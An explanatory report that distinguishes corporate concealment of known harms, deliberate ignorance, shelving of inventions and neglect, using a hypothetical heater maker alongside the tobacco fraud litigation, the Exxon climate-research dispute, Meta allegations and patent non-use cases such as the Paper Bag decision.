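# Deliberate suppression, incumbent neglect and the innovator's dilemma: how to tell them apart

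## What can happen to an unwelcome result inside a company

An unwelcome result is a finding or invention from a company's own research that would hurt its existing business if people acted on it, or even knew about it. Some of these results never leave the company. Managers may hide evidence that a product injures people, or withhold an invention that would compete with what they already sell. Other results go unused because nobody in charge understood what they meant, or because the company was busy serving its best existing customers. The business scholar Clayton Christensen called this last failure, which happens in well-run firms, the innovator's dilemma. These cases look much alike from outside because in each one the company had the result and did nothing with it.

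### One laboratory, three results

A hypothetical company makes most of the gas room heaters sold in its country. It earns a little on each heater and much more on the filter cartridge that owners replace every winter. In one year, its laboratory produces three unwelcome results.

A chemist runs the heater overnight in closed bedrooms and finds that once the cartridge is a few months old, the heater gives off enough carbon monoxide to make sleepers ill. Her report goes to the head of the laboratory, then to the chief executive and the company's lawyers, who read it closely and ask good questions. They tell her not to publish, and they collect the copies. They also leave the words "safe for overnight use" on the box.

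Two engineers elsewhere in the company build an electric wall panel that heats the same room, costs a third as much to make and needs no cartridge. It works, and the sales department thinks it would sell. The finance department then estimates how it would affect cartridge income. The company patents the panel, puts the prototype in a storeroom and turns down two manufacturers who ask for a licence.

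The last result is a battery-powered heating pad. It gives little heat and runs for forty minutes, and the only people who want one are market traders who stand outdoors all day. The sales managers show it to their biggest customers, hotels and landlords, who see no use for it. Next year's money goes to a quieter room heater, which the hotels have been requesting. Nobody forbids the pad. Its designer talks about it freely at a trade fair, moves to another project and eventually leaves. Ten years later, a small firm that started out selling pads to market traders has much better batteries and is selling heaters to hotels.

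### Four questions

The carbon monoxide study is a finding, a result about what a product does, while the panel and the pad are inventions, results that someone could make into a product or process. Outsiders can use a finding as soon as they hear of it. An owner can open a window or return the heater, and a regulator can order a recall. An invention helps nobody until someone manufactures it. A company can therefore keep a finding to itself by staying quiet, but keeping a workable invention out of other people's hands usually takes secrecy, or a patent and a refusal to license it. The two kinds of result can be linked. A safer heater would be an invention, but selling it would suggest to buyers that the old one was less safe. *Better, Faster, Cheaper* (Saunders and Levine, 2004) describes the same problem for a tobacco company and its "safer" cigarette.

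*Who in the company understood it?* A company can hold information that no person in it understands. Suppose the chemist had never run her study. The complaints desk has letters about headaches, the repair staff know that old cartridges clog, and a lawyer has settled two small claims from families who fell ill. An investigator who later put these together would say, correctly in a sense, that the company had the evidence all along, but each person had only one piece and no particular reason to look for the others. The sociologist Diane Vaughan similarly argues in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* that when work is divided finely enough, employees' individually legitimate acts can add up to a violation of the law that some of them know nothing about.

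Most of the definitions depend on whether anyone decided to stop the result. Concealment means knowingly withholding, or publicly contradicting, a finding of harm that outsiders would act on. Shelving means deciding not to use a workable invention while keeping others from using it, to protect existing sales. Deliberate suppression covers both and always implies a decision. Neglect means failing to act on information the company holds, without any decision to hide or shelve it.

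The heating pad is harder to classify because managers did choose the quieter heater over it in a budget meeting. But they did not stop anyone else from making pads, and they were not trying to protect heater sales, because they thought the pad too trivial to threaten anything. That is neglect, even if the decision looks foolish ten years later. An unused patent is not always a shelved invention, either. Saunders and Levine list ordinary reasons for leaving one unused: the invention may not work well enough, it may cost too much to produce, demand may have faded, or something better may have come along. They reserve "suppression" for cases where the owner also refuses to license the invention and does so to stifle competition. The wall panel meets that test, but would not have if the company had granted the two manufacturers their licences.

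A company may also stop a study before there is any result. Suppose the chemist proposes her bedroom study and a lawyer tells her to drop it because of what it might show. This is deliberate ignorance, which means choosing not to run or record a study for fear of the answer. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) discusses it together with the withholding of finished research, and the motive may well be the same. It still differs from deliberate suppression, because the company has only a suspicion, which may be wrong, rather than a known finding. It also leaves no hidden report to be found later, though with luck there will be a note of somebody advising against the study.

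The chemist's silence harmed the people who slept beside the heater. Shelving the panel harmed the buyers who went on paying for cartridges and the manufacturers who would have made the panel. In the case of the pad, the company mainly harmed itself, since the market traders got their pads from somebody else.

| What happened | What kind of result was it? | Who in the company understood it? | Did anyone decide to stop it? | Who was worse off? |
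|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concealment | A finding of harm | Managers who knew what it meant for users | Yes: they withheld it or publicly contradicted it | Users, and anyone else who would have acted on it |
| Deliberate ignorance | A finding that the company never obtained or never recorded | Nobody for certain; someone suspected enough to avoid the study | Yes: they stopped the study or the record of it | Users, if the suspicion was right |
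| Shelving | A workable invention | Managers who saw that it would take existing sales | Yes: they left it unused and kept others from using it | Buyers, and would-be competitors |
| Failure to respond to a market change | An invention, or news of one, that existing customers do not want | Its developers understood how it worked; managers misjudged where it would lead | No: they put the money elsewhere | Chiefly the company, its owners and its staff |
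| Failure to recognise a harm | Evidence of harm, often in scattered pieces | Nobody fully; people held parts of it or took it for normal | No | Users, and often the company later |

The two failures at the bottom of the table are both forms of neglect, but they have little else in common, since one makes a company lose its market and the other may harm a stranger's health.

In *Agnotology*, a collection of essays on how ignorance comes about, Proctor and Schiebinger (2008) offer an older scheme with nearly the same main division. They distinguish ignorance as a native state, which is whatever inquiry has not yet reached, from ignorance through selective attention, where looking at one thing means overlooking another, and from ignorance that somebody engineers as a strategy. The heating pad and the scattered complaints fit selective attention, while the hidden report and the locked-up panel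 fit strategy. The terms do not match perfectly, though. In their preface they write of "deliberate or inadvertent neglect", but under the definitions above, choosing not to look because of what one might see is deliberate ignorance rather than neglect.

Answers can also change with time. Leaving the headache letters in a drawer is neglect as long as nobody connects them with the clogged cartridges. If a manager understands the connection and puts the same letters back in the drawer so that no one outside the company will hear of it, the company has begun to conceal the problem.

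### Why the company is usually a dominant one

An incumbent is a company established in a market, and a dominant company is an incumbent with most of the sales. Any company can hide an unwelcome report, but a dominant one is more likely to have such a report and has more to lose by acting on it.

Most small firms cannot afford to study things they have no immediate use for. Large firms often can, and they have a reason to. *Back to Basics* (Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde, 2019) uses the standard distinction between applied research, which aims at a specific recognised need, and basic research, which people do without specific applications in mind. It takes up the economist Richard Nelson's 1959 argument that a company with a broad technological base can expect to find some use for its research, whatever the results. The heater company can pay for work on batteries and wall panels because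 it might use either. The same breadth means that some results will be useless to the existing business or a danger to it.

Results also get lost more easily in a large company. Long-term research has few milestones that a non-specialist can judge. According to Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2019) in *The Changing Structure of American Innovation*, it therefore survives inside a company only if someone protects it from the short-term targets of the business divisions. That protection also distances the researchers from those divisions. A laboratory that does not answer to the sales department may produce things that the sales department never properly hears about, even if nobody intends this.

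The maker of a product knows how it works, hears from its users and holds data that outsiders lack. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that the maker is therefore often the first able to notice harm. They add that many digital products record their users' behaviour as part of normal operation, so a technology company may find evidence of harm without setting out to study it.

A result may also be unwelcome because it threatens cannibalisation, the loss of a company's existing sales to its own new product. Suppose heaters and cartridges bring in a profit of 100 a year, and the wall panel would bring in 110 but wipe out the heater business. The panel is then worth only 10 to the company, but 110 to a newcomer with no heaters to lose. If the panel would bring in only 60, the company would lose 40 by selling it, while the newcomer would still gain 60. Economists call this the replacement effect,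 because the dominant firm mostly replaces itself. Shapiro (2012), in *Competition and Innovation*, traces the idea to Kenneth Arrow, who argued in 1962 that a monopolist's existing profits weaken its incentive to innovate. This holds only while the company can count on keeping its heater sales. If someone else is going to sell panels regardless, the company will lose the 100 anyway and might as well sell panels itself. The company's patent on the panel therefore matters as much as the prototype, because it can stop others from selling panels.

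Dominant firms can still be good at research. Shapiro compares Arrow's position with that of Joseph Schumpeter, who credited large firms with a great deal of innovation, and concludes that the two are compatible. Firms that aren't dominant can also suppress results. Saunders and Levine reject the view that only monopolies do it. They suspected that shelving was more common in markets with few sellers, but lacked the industry data to settle the question.

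A finding of harm puts existing revenue at risk in a different way. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that many problems are cheap to fix and others require a recall that the company can survive. A company is most tempted to say nothing when no remedy would preserve its profits. The chief executive will probably order a new cartridge seal if that stops the carbon monoxide, but if the only remedy is to stop selling gas heaters, the chemist's report threatens the whole company.

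### Why it matters which one it was

The most obvious reason to tell these cases apart is to assign blame fairly. The chief executive who left "safe for overnight use" on the box knew that it was false and that people would rely on it. The managers who passed over the heating pad made a poor guess about batteries. The case of the scattered complaints falls between these two, because people were harmed but nobody chose to harm them. The dispute there is over whether somebody should have noticed. A company can fairly be blamed for failing to notice, but that is a different charge from lying.

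The three cases differ more sharply in law. Proctor and Schiebinger observe that lawsuits over dangerous products often come down to "Who knew what, and when?" For a shelved invention, knowledge and motive may hardly matter. Saunders and Levine explain that American courts treat a patent as private property that its owner may use or leave unused for any reason, so non-use by itself breaks no antitrust rule. The heater company's executives could therefore admit in an American court that they shelved the panel to protect cartridge sales, and the admission alone would not make their decision unlawful. A similar admission about the carbon monoxide report could ruin them. With the pad, the company wronged no outsider, but its own shareholders have a grievance.

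The right remedy also depends on the cause. Compulsory licensing, one of the measures Saunders and Levine consider, would let the two manufacturers who wanted the wall panel make it. It would not have helped with the pad, which anyone was already free to make. A legal duty to disclose findings of harm would cover the chemist's report but not the headache letters, because nobody had found anything to disclose. It would also give the lawyer who vetoes studies another reason to veto them.

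Punishment has the same limits. Vaughan describes the common view of the corporate wrongdoer as an "amoral calculator", who breaks the law whenever the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty. Heavier penalties make sense against such a person, and Vaughan grants that this view may often be accurate. But if nobody weighed the gain against the penalty, a heavier penalty would not have prevented the failure. Dismissing the people involved leaves their successors with the same divided jobs and routines, so they are likely to repeat the failure in time. At the heater company, paying someone to compare the complaint letters with the repair logs would do more good.

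## Hiding a known harm, and avoiding knowledge of one

The heater company clearly concealed the chemist's report. Real cases are harder to judge because outsiders usually have only some old memos and public statements and must infer the rest. It helps to split the definition into four conditions and look for evidence of each.

A company hides a known harm only if someone with authority there believes the finding of harm. That person need not be certain, since scientists seldom are, but a vague worry or an unread file is not enough. The finding must also matter enough that outsiders would act differently if they had it, and the company must deliberately withhold it or publicly contradict it. If a report stays unpublished because its author changed jobs and nobody picked it up, the company has neglected it.

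### The cigarette makers

In 1999 the United States government sued nine cigarette manufacturers and two of their trade organisations for fraud under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, which is best known from mafia trials but also allows civil suits. After a nine-month trial, the judge found in August 2006 that the companies had schemed for decades to deceive smokers. The companies appealed on almost every point, but the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld most of the judgment in *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009).

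The evidence that tobacco companies knew of the harm was very strong. William Farone, a scientist at Philip Morris for eighteen years, testified that he had never spoken to a scientist there who denied that smoking caused disease. The executives he dealt with asked how the company should respond to the evidence, not whether it was sound. Brown & Williamson's general counsel wrote in a confidential 1963 memorandum that the company was in the business of selling nicotine, which he called an addictive drug.

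Tobacco companies' researchers understood that smokers who switch to "light", or low-tar, cigarettes make up for the missing nicotine by inhaling more deeply, smoking more cigarettes or covering the ventilation holes with their fingers. As a result, they take in no less tar than before. For some time the companies understood this better than public health researchers or regulators did, and they kept selling the brands to smokers who were worried about their health.

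The tobacco companies had a better argument about secondhand smoke. Scientists did not reach a consensus on its dangers until the Surgeon General's report of 1986, and some still had doubts afterwards. The D.C. Circuit answered that the companies' own research had pointed to the hazard since the 1970s, and that their own knowledge was what counted. In 1980, a Philip Morris scientist reviewed a paper reporting damage to the airways of exposed nonsmokers. He found little to criticise and thought the paper could be very damaging to the industry.

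The court's answer seems right, because a company can know something before the scientific community does, and its silence does the most harm then. By the same reasoning, a company whose scientists sincerely disagree with a growing consensus is not concealing anything, even if it is badly wrong.

On whether the finding mattered to outsiders, the companies argued that the public already knew smoking was dangerous, so nobody would have believed their denials. The judges replied that the legal test is whether a reasonable person would consider the subject important when deciding whether to buy. The government did not have to show that anyone believed a particular denial or bought a packet because of it. That test is fairly easy to meet. Concealment, as defined here, is slightly stricter because it requires that outsiders would have acted on the finding. The case of light cigarettes probably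 meets that requirement too, since some buyers had been thinking of quitting.

The companies both withheld findings and contradicted them. Five company presidents met in 1953 to plan a response to public concern about smoking. In January 1954 the companies published a full-page newspaper advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", which presented the link between smoking and lung cancer as unproven. They held that position for more than forty years. The trial judge also found that they had suppressed research and that employees and lawyers had destroyed documents.

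The public statements made the case much easier to prove. In 1971 Joseph Cullman, the president of Philip Morris, denied on television that cigarettes endangered pregnant women or their babies. His own head of research had told him otherwise two years earlier. If he had turned down the interview, the government would have had to argue about whether he owed the public that information. A statement can also mislead without being literally false. The companies said they had merely used an older, narrower meaning of "addiction", but the courts found that they had done so to make quitting sound no harder than giving up an everyday habit.

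The last condition, intent, raised the hardest legal question, because a corporation has no mind of its own. One approach is to combine everything the employees know and infer that the company meant to deceive if its public statements conflict with that knowledge. In their *Response and Reply Brief for Defendants-Appellants*, the defendants argued that the trial judge had wrongly based intent on their "collective knowledge". The appeals judges also doubted this approach and looked instead at the state of mind of the individual officers who made, ordered or approved each statement.

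They did, however, allow the trial judge to infer that state of mind from circumstances. If a company's research keeps reaching the same conclusion, its internal memoranda accept it, and the chief executive then says the opposite in public, a court may infer that he intended to deceive, even without proof that he received the memoranda. Reckless disregard for the truth is also enough. Some of the evidence was more direct. The head of public relations at the Tobacco Institute, one of the trade organisations, warned its president that their basic position exposed them to a charge, and possibly a finding, of misleading people to sell cigarettes.

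Philip Morris's parent company tried again in Altria Group's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2010), asking the Supreme Court whether a corporation can intend fraud without any evidence that a particular individual did. The Court declined to hear the case. The question is a little unfair to the appeals judges, who had required individual intent and thought the evidence showed it, but the worry behind it is reasonable. "He must have known" is a strong inference only when the finding concerns something senior people think about all the time. Whether cigarettes cause cancer was plainly such a matter for a cigarette company, but the inference would be much weaker for a small car part, such as General Motors' faulty ignition switch.

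Adding up what each employee knew would also make the heater company guilty of fraud over the headache letters, even though nobody had connected them with the clogged cartridges. Requiring at least one individual to be guilty keeps neglect separate from concealment.

The government also accused the companies of deliberately keeping feasible, less hazardous cigarettes off the market, as people still allege about Liggett's unsold "safer" cigarette. The trial judge found that the government had failed to prove this shelving, even though it had access to the same files and there was little doubt that the companies had concealed a harm.

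### Did Exxon hide its climate research?

In 2015 journalists published internal documents showing that Exxon scientists had warned their managers about global warming since 1977. Campaigners summed this up as "Exxon Knew". In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) tried to measure how much the company knew.

They searched 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed publications by the company's scientists for temperature projections. Seven internal memos from 1977 to 1985 and five peer-reviewed papers from 1985 to 2003 contained a total of sixteen projections. Twelve of the projections came from models that company scientists had built or run, mostly with academic co-authors, and the scientists had reproduced the other four from outside work. The researchers compared each projection with the temperatures that followed, up to 2019 at the latest.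 They counted a projection as consistent if its trend differed from the observed trend by no more than the statistical uncertainty.

Ten of the sixteen projections passed, or 63%. A projection can also fail because its author guessed future emissions wrongly, even if the climate model was good, so the researchers ran a second comparison that accounted for the heat-trapping gas actually added to the air. Twelve projections passed that comparison. Some graphs contained several projections for different emission levels. When each graph or table is counted only once, ten of twelve passed the first comparison, or 83%, and nine of twelve passed the second. These results give the study's headline range of 63 to 83%.

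On average, the company's scientists projected warming of 0.20°C per decade, give or take 0.04°C. Eighteen academic and government projections from roughly the same period averaged 0.19°C. Supran and colleagues also calculated a skill score for the projections. A score of 100% is a perfect match, and a score below zero is worse than predicting no change. The company's projections averaged 67%, compared with 69% for the academic and government ones.

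The uncertainty that the scientists reported is better evidence of what they knew at the time than accuracy in hindsight, which a lucky guess could also achieve. A manager in 1982 could not tell which graph would turn out to be right. The reported uncertainty was about 21% either way, not much wider than the 16% in independent work, and it excluded the possibility that human activity would cause no warming.

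Some of the documents were less alarming than others. Supran and Oreskes (2017), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, quote a 1982 internal document whose author saw no unambiguous evidence yet that the earth was warming. The same document gives a best estimate of 1.3 to 3.1°C of warming if carbon dioxide doubled. The two statements are consistent, because warming can be predicted before it can be detected. The company's scientists mostly expected the effect to become detectable around 2000, which was close to when it did.

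The company's public statements were quite different. A 1988 internal memo described a strategy of emphasising the uncertainty in the science. In 2000 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that the science was not understood well enough to make reasonable predictions, and in 2013 his successor, Rex Tillerson, called climate models "not competent".

ExxonMobil (2015) answered the original reports by saying it had done its climate research openly for nearly forty years, with universities and government agencies, and had produced more than fifty peer-reviewed publications. It accused activists of picking out statements that made its researchers sound more certain than they had been. When the 2023 study appeared, Scientific American quoted a spokesman who said the company's understanding had developed along with that of the broader scientific community. Michigan Public (2023) noted that the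 company had replied before publication and had not addressed the paper's specifics.

The 2023 study supports part of this defence. If Exxon's scientists and academic scientists knew about the same amount, there was no great secret to keep. The US Department of Energy published the projection with the highest skill score, 99%, in a 1985 volume. Some documents were confidential, including a 1982 briefing for managers marked as proprietary, but the central finding was available to anyone who read the literature.

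In 2017, Supran and Oreskes stressed that they were asking how ExxonMobil had communicated about climate change research, not whether it had "suppressed" it. They compared 187 documents, including 36 "advertorials", paid advertisements in *The New York Times* that resemble opinion articles. To be fair to the company, they excused doubts about whether the world was warming if it expressed them by 1990, and doubts about whether humans were responsible if it expressed them by 1995. 83% of the peer-reviewed papers and 80% of the internal documents acknowledged that climate change was real and human-caused. Only 12% of the advertorials did, while 81% expressed doubt. When the company complained that they had accused it of hiding its science, they called the complaint a straw man in their *Los Angeles Times* article *Yes, ExxonMobil misled the public* (2017).

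Exxon's vice president of research, Vijay Swarup, later published a rebuttal alleging at least two methodological flaws, according to Inside Climate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research*. One difficulty with the comparison is that Exxon and Mobil were separate companies until 1999, so an earlier Mobil advertisement does not show that anyone at Exxon was contradicting Exxon's own scientists. In an addendum, Supran and Oreskes replied that Mobil had also been doing mainstream climate research before the merger, even as it ran advertisements challenging that science. The objection does not apply to what Raymond and Tillerson said after the merger. Supran and Oreskes have given expert input to some of the lawsuits against oil companies.

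So there is good support for the claim that Exxon contradicted its research, but the claim that it hid the research is mostly wrong. This report counts public contradiction as concealment even when the finding is in print, because most people get their information from newspapers and television rather than Department of Energy volumes. The harm is different from that in the cigarette case, though, because a determined regulator could have found the climate papers in a library but not the cigarette companies' work on light brands.

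Intent is the least settled of the four conditions. The 1988 memo suggests a deliberate strategy, but an executive might have sincerely distrusted the company's own modellers, and ruling that out would take evidence about individuals. More than two dozen claims accuse oil companies of misleading the public about climate change. Kusnetz (2026), in *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*, reports that a case brought by Boulder, Colorado, may determine whether they can proceed. Ford (2026), in *The Supreme Court Splinters in an Important Climate Case*, thought the outcome was uncertain after the justices heard arguments in October.

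### When silence pays

Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that companies hide findings when no remedy would preserve their profits, and they give Exxon and the asbestos industry as examples. They write that Exxon chose not to disclose its findings, which overlooks the published papers. But their argument about incentives does not depend on the Exxon example, and some arithmetic shows why the argument is a good one.

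Suppose the heater company makes 100 a year, and the truth about carbon monoxide will come out in ten years whatever it does, when lawsuits and fines will cost it 400. If a new seal costing 5 a year would fix the problem, ten years of silence would save only 50, so even a ruthless chief executive would fit the seal. If the only remedy is to stop selling gas heaters, ten years of silence would earn 1,000, so the delay is profitable even though the secret eventually comes out. The penalty would have to exceed 1,000 to make silence unprofitable, and by then the company might not have enough money left to pay it.

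This assumes that customers keep buying in the meantime. Economists once had a good reason to doubt that they would. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that buyers should treat a seller's silence as bad news. Suppose heaters come in four equally common grades of safety, worth 100, 80, 60 and 40 to a buyer who knows the grade. Every maker knows its heater's grade and can prove it at no cost.

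If all the makers stay silent, buyers will pay the average, 70. The makers of the two better grades can get more by publishing their test results, so they publish. Buyers then know that a silent maker has one of the two worse grades, and they pay only 50. The maker of the grade worth 60 therefore publishes too. Only the maker of the worst grade is still silent, and buyers can infer its grade from that. Economists call this process unravelling.

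Unravelling requires one company to speak first. The evidence in the Philip Morris case included a 1953 agreement among cigarette manufacturers that none of them would seek an advantage by suggesting that its cigarettes were less risky than the others. Whatever its purpose, an agreement like that prevents unravelling from starting.

A company can also hide a harm by staying silent, without any agreement. In 1985 Ronald Dye pointed out that outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has any information to disclose. A company hiding a bad result can therefore look the same as one that never ran a test.

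Suppose a thousand companies each have a product worth 100 if it is safe and 40 if it is harmful. Each product has a 30% chance of being harmful, so it is worth 82 on average. Half the companies have tested their products. Of these 500, 350 got good results and published them, while 150 got bad results and published nothing. The 500 that did not test are silent too, and 150 of their products are also harmful. That makes 650 silent companies, 300 of them with harmful products. A buyer dealing with a silent company should therefore put the chance of harm at 46% and pay about 72.

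The company with the bad result gets 72 for something worth 40. Companies that honestly have not tested pay for this, because they get 72 instead of 82. As outsiders become more confident that a company has tested, the advantage of hiding a bad result shrinks:

| Chance, in outsiders' eyes, that the company has tested | Chance that a silent company's product is harmful | What outsiders will pay for it | Gain from hiding a bad result |
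|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 82 | 42 |
| 50% | 46% | 72 | 32 |
| 90% | 81% | 51 | 11 |
| 100% | 100% | 40 | 0 |

For any other probability of testing, q, the price is (82(1 − q) + 12q) ÷ (1 − 0.7q). The numerator is the total value of the untested products and the harmful tested ones, and the denominator is the share of companies that stay silent. If testing is certain (q = 1), the price is 40 and Grossman and Milgrom's result holds again.

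The price falls fastest as suspicion nears certainty. Going from no suspicion to an even chance takes only 10 off the price, but going from 90% to certainty takes off another 11. A company with a bad result can therefore tolerate a lot of general suspicion, as long as nobody can prove that the study exists. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, technology companies bind their scientists with extensive non-disclosure agreements and require approval before publication. Such agreements may protect ordinary trade secrets, but they also keep outsiders from learning which studies a company has run. Clinical trial registers, by contrast, list a study before anyone knows the result, so outsiders can notice if it never appears in a journal.

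In the model, companies can keep quiet but cannot announce a false result, which is more or less what the cigarette makers did for forty years. Laws against fraud make this assumption more realistic, because they make a false statement riskier than silence. The model also assumes that buyers think about which companies have tested what, but most people buying a heater just read the box.

### Choosing not to find out

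Making companies disclose their safety results stops them from hiding existing studies, but it can also lead them to run fewer studies, as Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1985.

Suppose that testing the same product costs 1. Without a duty to disclose, buyers who think nobody has tested will pay 82. A company that tests in private has a 70% chance of a good result, which it can publish and sell at 100. If the result is bad, it says nothing and still gets 82. It receives 94.6 on average, so the test is well worth its cost. Buyers will eventually realise that companies are testing, and will then pay only 40 for a product with no published result. A company that tests will now receive only 82 on average, but one that does not will get 40, so companies will keep testing. Buyers end up knowing which products are harmful even though no law requires disclosure.

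If companies must disclose every result and they obey, a company that tests gets 100 or 40, which averages 82, and pays 1 for the test. A company that does not test can truthfully say that it has nothing to disclose, and buyers pay it 82, so it saves the cost of the test. Because the company can no longer hide a bad result, it has no reason to run the study.

Real companies have other reasons to test, mainly to fix what they find. A company may want the chemist's study, even if it has to publish the result, if a new seal would fix the heater. But if nothing would fix it, the study can only hurt the company. A company therefore has the most reason not to investigate the harms it would most like to conceal. Bak-Coleman and colleagues similarly say that a company that merely suspects a threatening result has an incentive to control or suppress the research.

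Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell later concluded that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Mandatory disclosure makes better use of the information companies already have, but voluntary disclosure may lead them to gather more. The difference disappears under strict liability, where a company pays for all the harm its product causes, even if it wasn't careless, and so gains nothing by hiding the risk. In practice, injured people often cannot prove what injured them, so companies seldom pay for all the harm.

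Another solution is to require the test itself, as drug regulators do before they allow a medicine on the market. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) similarly argues that AI regulation should begin by getting the risks identified and studied. A duty to test is more expensive than a duty to disclose, and someone has to decide in advance which tests are worth running.

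Courts also have a way to deal with people who deliberately avoid learning the truth. The leading American statement of it is in *Global-Tech v. SEB*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2011. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, had bought one of SEB's deep fryers and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any patents, but did not mention that it had copied SEB's. The lawyer found no infringement. Pentalpha later said it had not known about SEB's American patent.

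The Court treated this as wilful blindness, which counts as knowledge. The defendant must believe it highly probable that the fact is true and must take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. The Court set these requirements to distinguish wilful blindness from recklessness, where someone knows of a substantial risk and goes ahead anyway, and from negligence, where someone should have known of the risk but did not.

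The lawyer at the heater company who tells the chemist to drop her bedroom study meets both requirements if he has seen the headache letters, thinks the heater is probably poisoning people and wants no written record of it. If he merely dislikes studies that might turn up something awkward, he probably fails the first. That is still deliberate ignorance in the ordinary sense, though the law may not treat it as knowledge. A company that never thinks of running the study fails both requirements.

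A company cannot escape liability for fraud by keeping its scientists ignorant while its advertising department reassures the public. In the Philip Morris case, reckless disregard for the truth was enough to establish intent to defraud, so a confident statement that a product is safe can be fraudulent even if the speaker did not try to avoid the evidence.

When the cigarette makers funded outside research through the Council for Tobacco Research, they already knew that nicotine was addictive and smoking dangerous, so their funding choices were mostly not deliberate ignorance, even though they look like it. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) describes how the people who chose the projects, usually lawyers rather than scientists, refused proposals that acknowledged either fact. Most of the money went to research unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. This let the companies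 avoid paying for more evidence that the public might see.

The tobacco companies' work on secondhand smoke is closer to avoiding knowledge. The D.C. Circuit described internal documents in which the companies worried that their own research might produce unfavourable results. They responded by setting up a jointly funded centre that would appear independent. The research went on, so they did not quite refuse to look, but their fear of the results led them to change who did the research and under whose name.

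More recently, four staff members at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and makes virtual reality headsets, gave the US Congress internal documents to support their allegation that the company had hidden research on risks to children. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, the staff members alleged that Meta had deleted or edited evidence of harm that its researchers had already gathered. They also alleged that its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data, including data on children using virtual reality, to avoid regulatory concerns. Meta replied that any such deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy.

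Deleting evidence of a harm that researchers have already found would be concealment if the purpose was to keep the evidence from outsiders. Advising researchers not to collect the evidence would be deliberate ignorance if the purpose was to avoid learning what it would show. Bak-Coleman and colleagues count both events as evidence that technology companies wilfully avoid research on suspected harms. That conclusion is too strong, because the events are only alleged and the motive is disputed.

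Leaked documents suggest that Meta employees had worried since at least 2017 about children lying about their ages to use headsets meant for older people. That helps to show that someone suspected a problem, but not that the lawyers believed harm was highly probable. Meta's explanation is also plausible on its face, since American law restricts the personal information that companies may collect from children under 13 without a parent's consent. But the same law gives companies a reason to avoid learning that a user is a child, because the duties for a service aimed at a general audience begin when the company actually knows this about a particular user.

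The lawyers' exact advice would help to settle whether Meta's concern was privacy. Meta's account would be much more believable if they suggested ways to protect privacy, such as asking parents for consent or removing the children's names from the data. If they told researchers to stop asking about children altogether, and gave regulators as the reason, privacy would look more like an excuse.

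## Declining to sell an invention that threatens existing products

A company can shelve an invention without lying to anyone or making anyone ill. By 1976 the Romanoff Caviar Company had developed an artificial caviar that would have sold for a quarter of the price of the best real caviar. According to Saunders and Levine, Romanoff wanted it as a defence against a similar Soviet product, and apparently never sold it because it did not want to compete with itself in the small American market. Romanoff's customers may have missed out on a cheaper product as a result.

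Romanoff's motive seems clear, but shelving an invention also means keeping others from using it. If other companies were free to make artificial caviar, Romanoff only declined to make it, which isn't shelving. Saunders and Levine quote a stricter definition, from a 1956 book by Floyd Vaughan, that also requires the invention to be at least as good as anything in use. That seems too strict, since many people would buy slightly worse caviar at a quarter of the price.

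Most unused inventions are unused for more ordinary reasons. *Used, blocking and sleeping patents* (Torrisi, Gambardella and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes patents that a company leaves unused to block its competitors from "sleeping" patents, whose owners could not turn the invention into a product or find anyone to buy or license it. A company may also hold a patent and decide later whether to use it, which can be sensible when demand is very uncertain. In the meantime, it looks much like a company that has shelved the invention.

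Sometimes a company blocks an invention it does not own. The drug company Amgen held the main patents on EPO, an expensive treatment for anaemia. A scientist at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found a protein that kept EPO in the body for longer, so that patients would need less of it. The laboratory offered the invention to Amgen and other drug companies, but none took it. Saunders and Levine quote the laboratory's licensing officer, who wrote unofficially that Amgen feared for its sales and that nobody else could use the protein without rights to EPO. Amgen's patents therefore had much the same effect as shelving an invention of its own. The evidence about its motive is thin, since it consists of an e-mail from someone who had failed to sell the company a licence.

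### Why the law usually allows it

The leading American case concerned a machine, invented by a man named Liddell, for folding the bottoms of paper bags. The Eastern Paper Bag Company owned the patent but never put the machine into commercial use. The Continental Paper Bag Company had a successful machine that the lower courts found to infringe the patent. Continental argued that a court should not grant an injunction to an owner that had unreasonably left its invention unused for years. The trial court found that Eastern was rich, had kept the invention out of use and collected patents to shut out competitors.

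In 1908 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Eastern in the *Paper Bag Patent Case*, even though Eastern had not used its patented invention. Continental said Eastern wanted to make more money with its old machines than it could with new ones after paying to build them. Even if that was true, the justices did not think the non-use was clearly unreasonable. Nobody had shown that bags had become scarce or more expensive. The justices wrote that property owners may use their property or not "without question of motive".

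The majority reasoned that an inventor could have kept the machine secret, and that Congress offers inventors an exclusive right so that they will disclose their inventions. They also thought Congress would have required patent holders to use their inventions if it had wanted that. An 1832 law had required foreign patent holders to introduce their inventions in the United States within a year, and Congress had repealed it in 1836. The Court left open whether the public interest might someday justify refusing an injunction. Justice Harlan, who dissented, thought it already did.

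The Court went further in *Hartford-Empire v. United States* (1945), saying that a patent owner is not a trustee for the public and has no obligation to use an invention or let others use it. The same year, in *Special Equipment v. Coe*, the inventor of a pear-canning machine sought a separate patent on part of the machine to stop competitors from developing something similar. The majority saw no question of suppression. Justice William O. Douglas argued in dissent that a patent is a privilege granted for a public purpose, that the Court had put the owner's self-interest first in *Paper Bag*, and that suppression had become common as a result.

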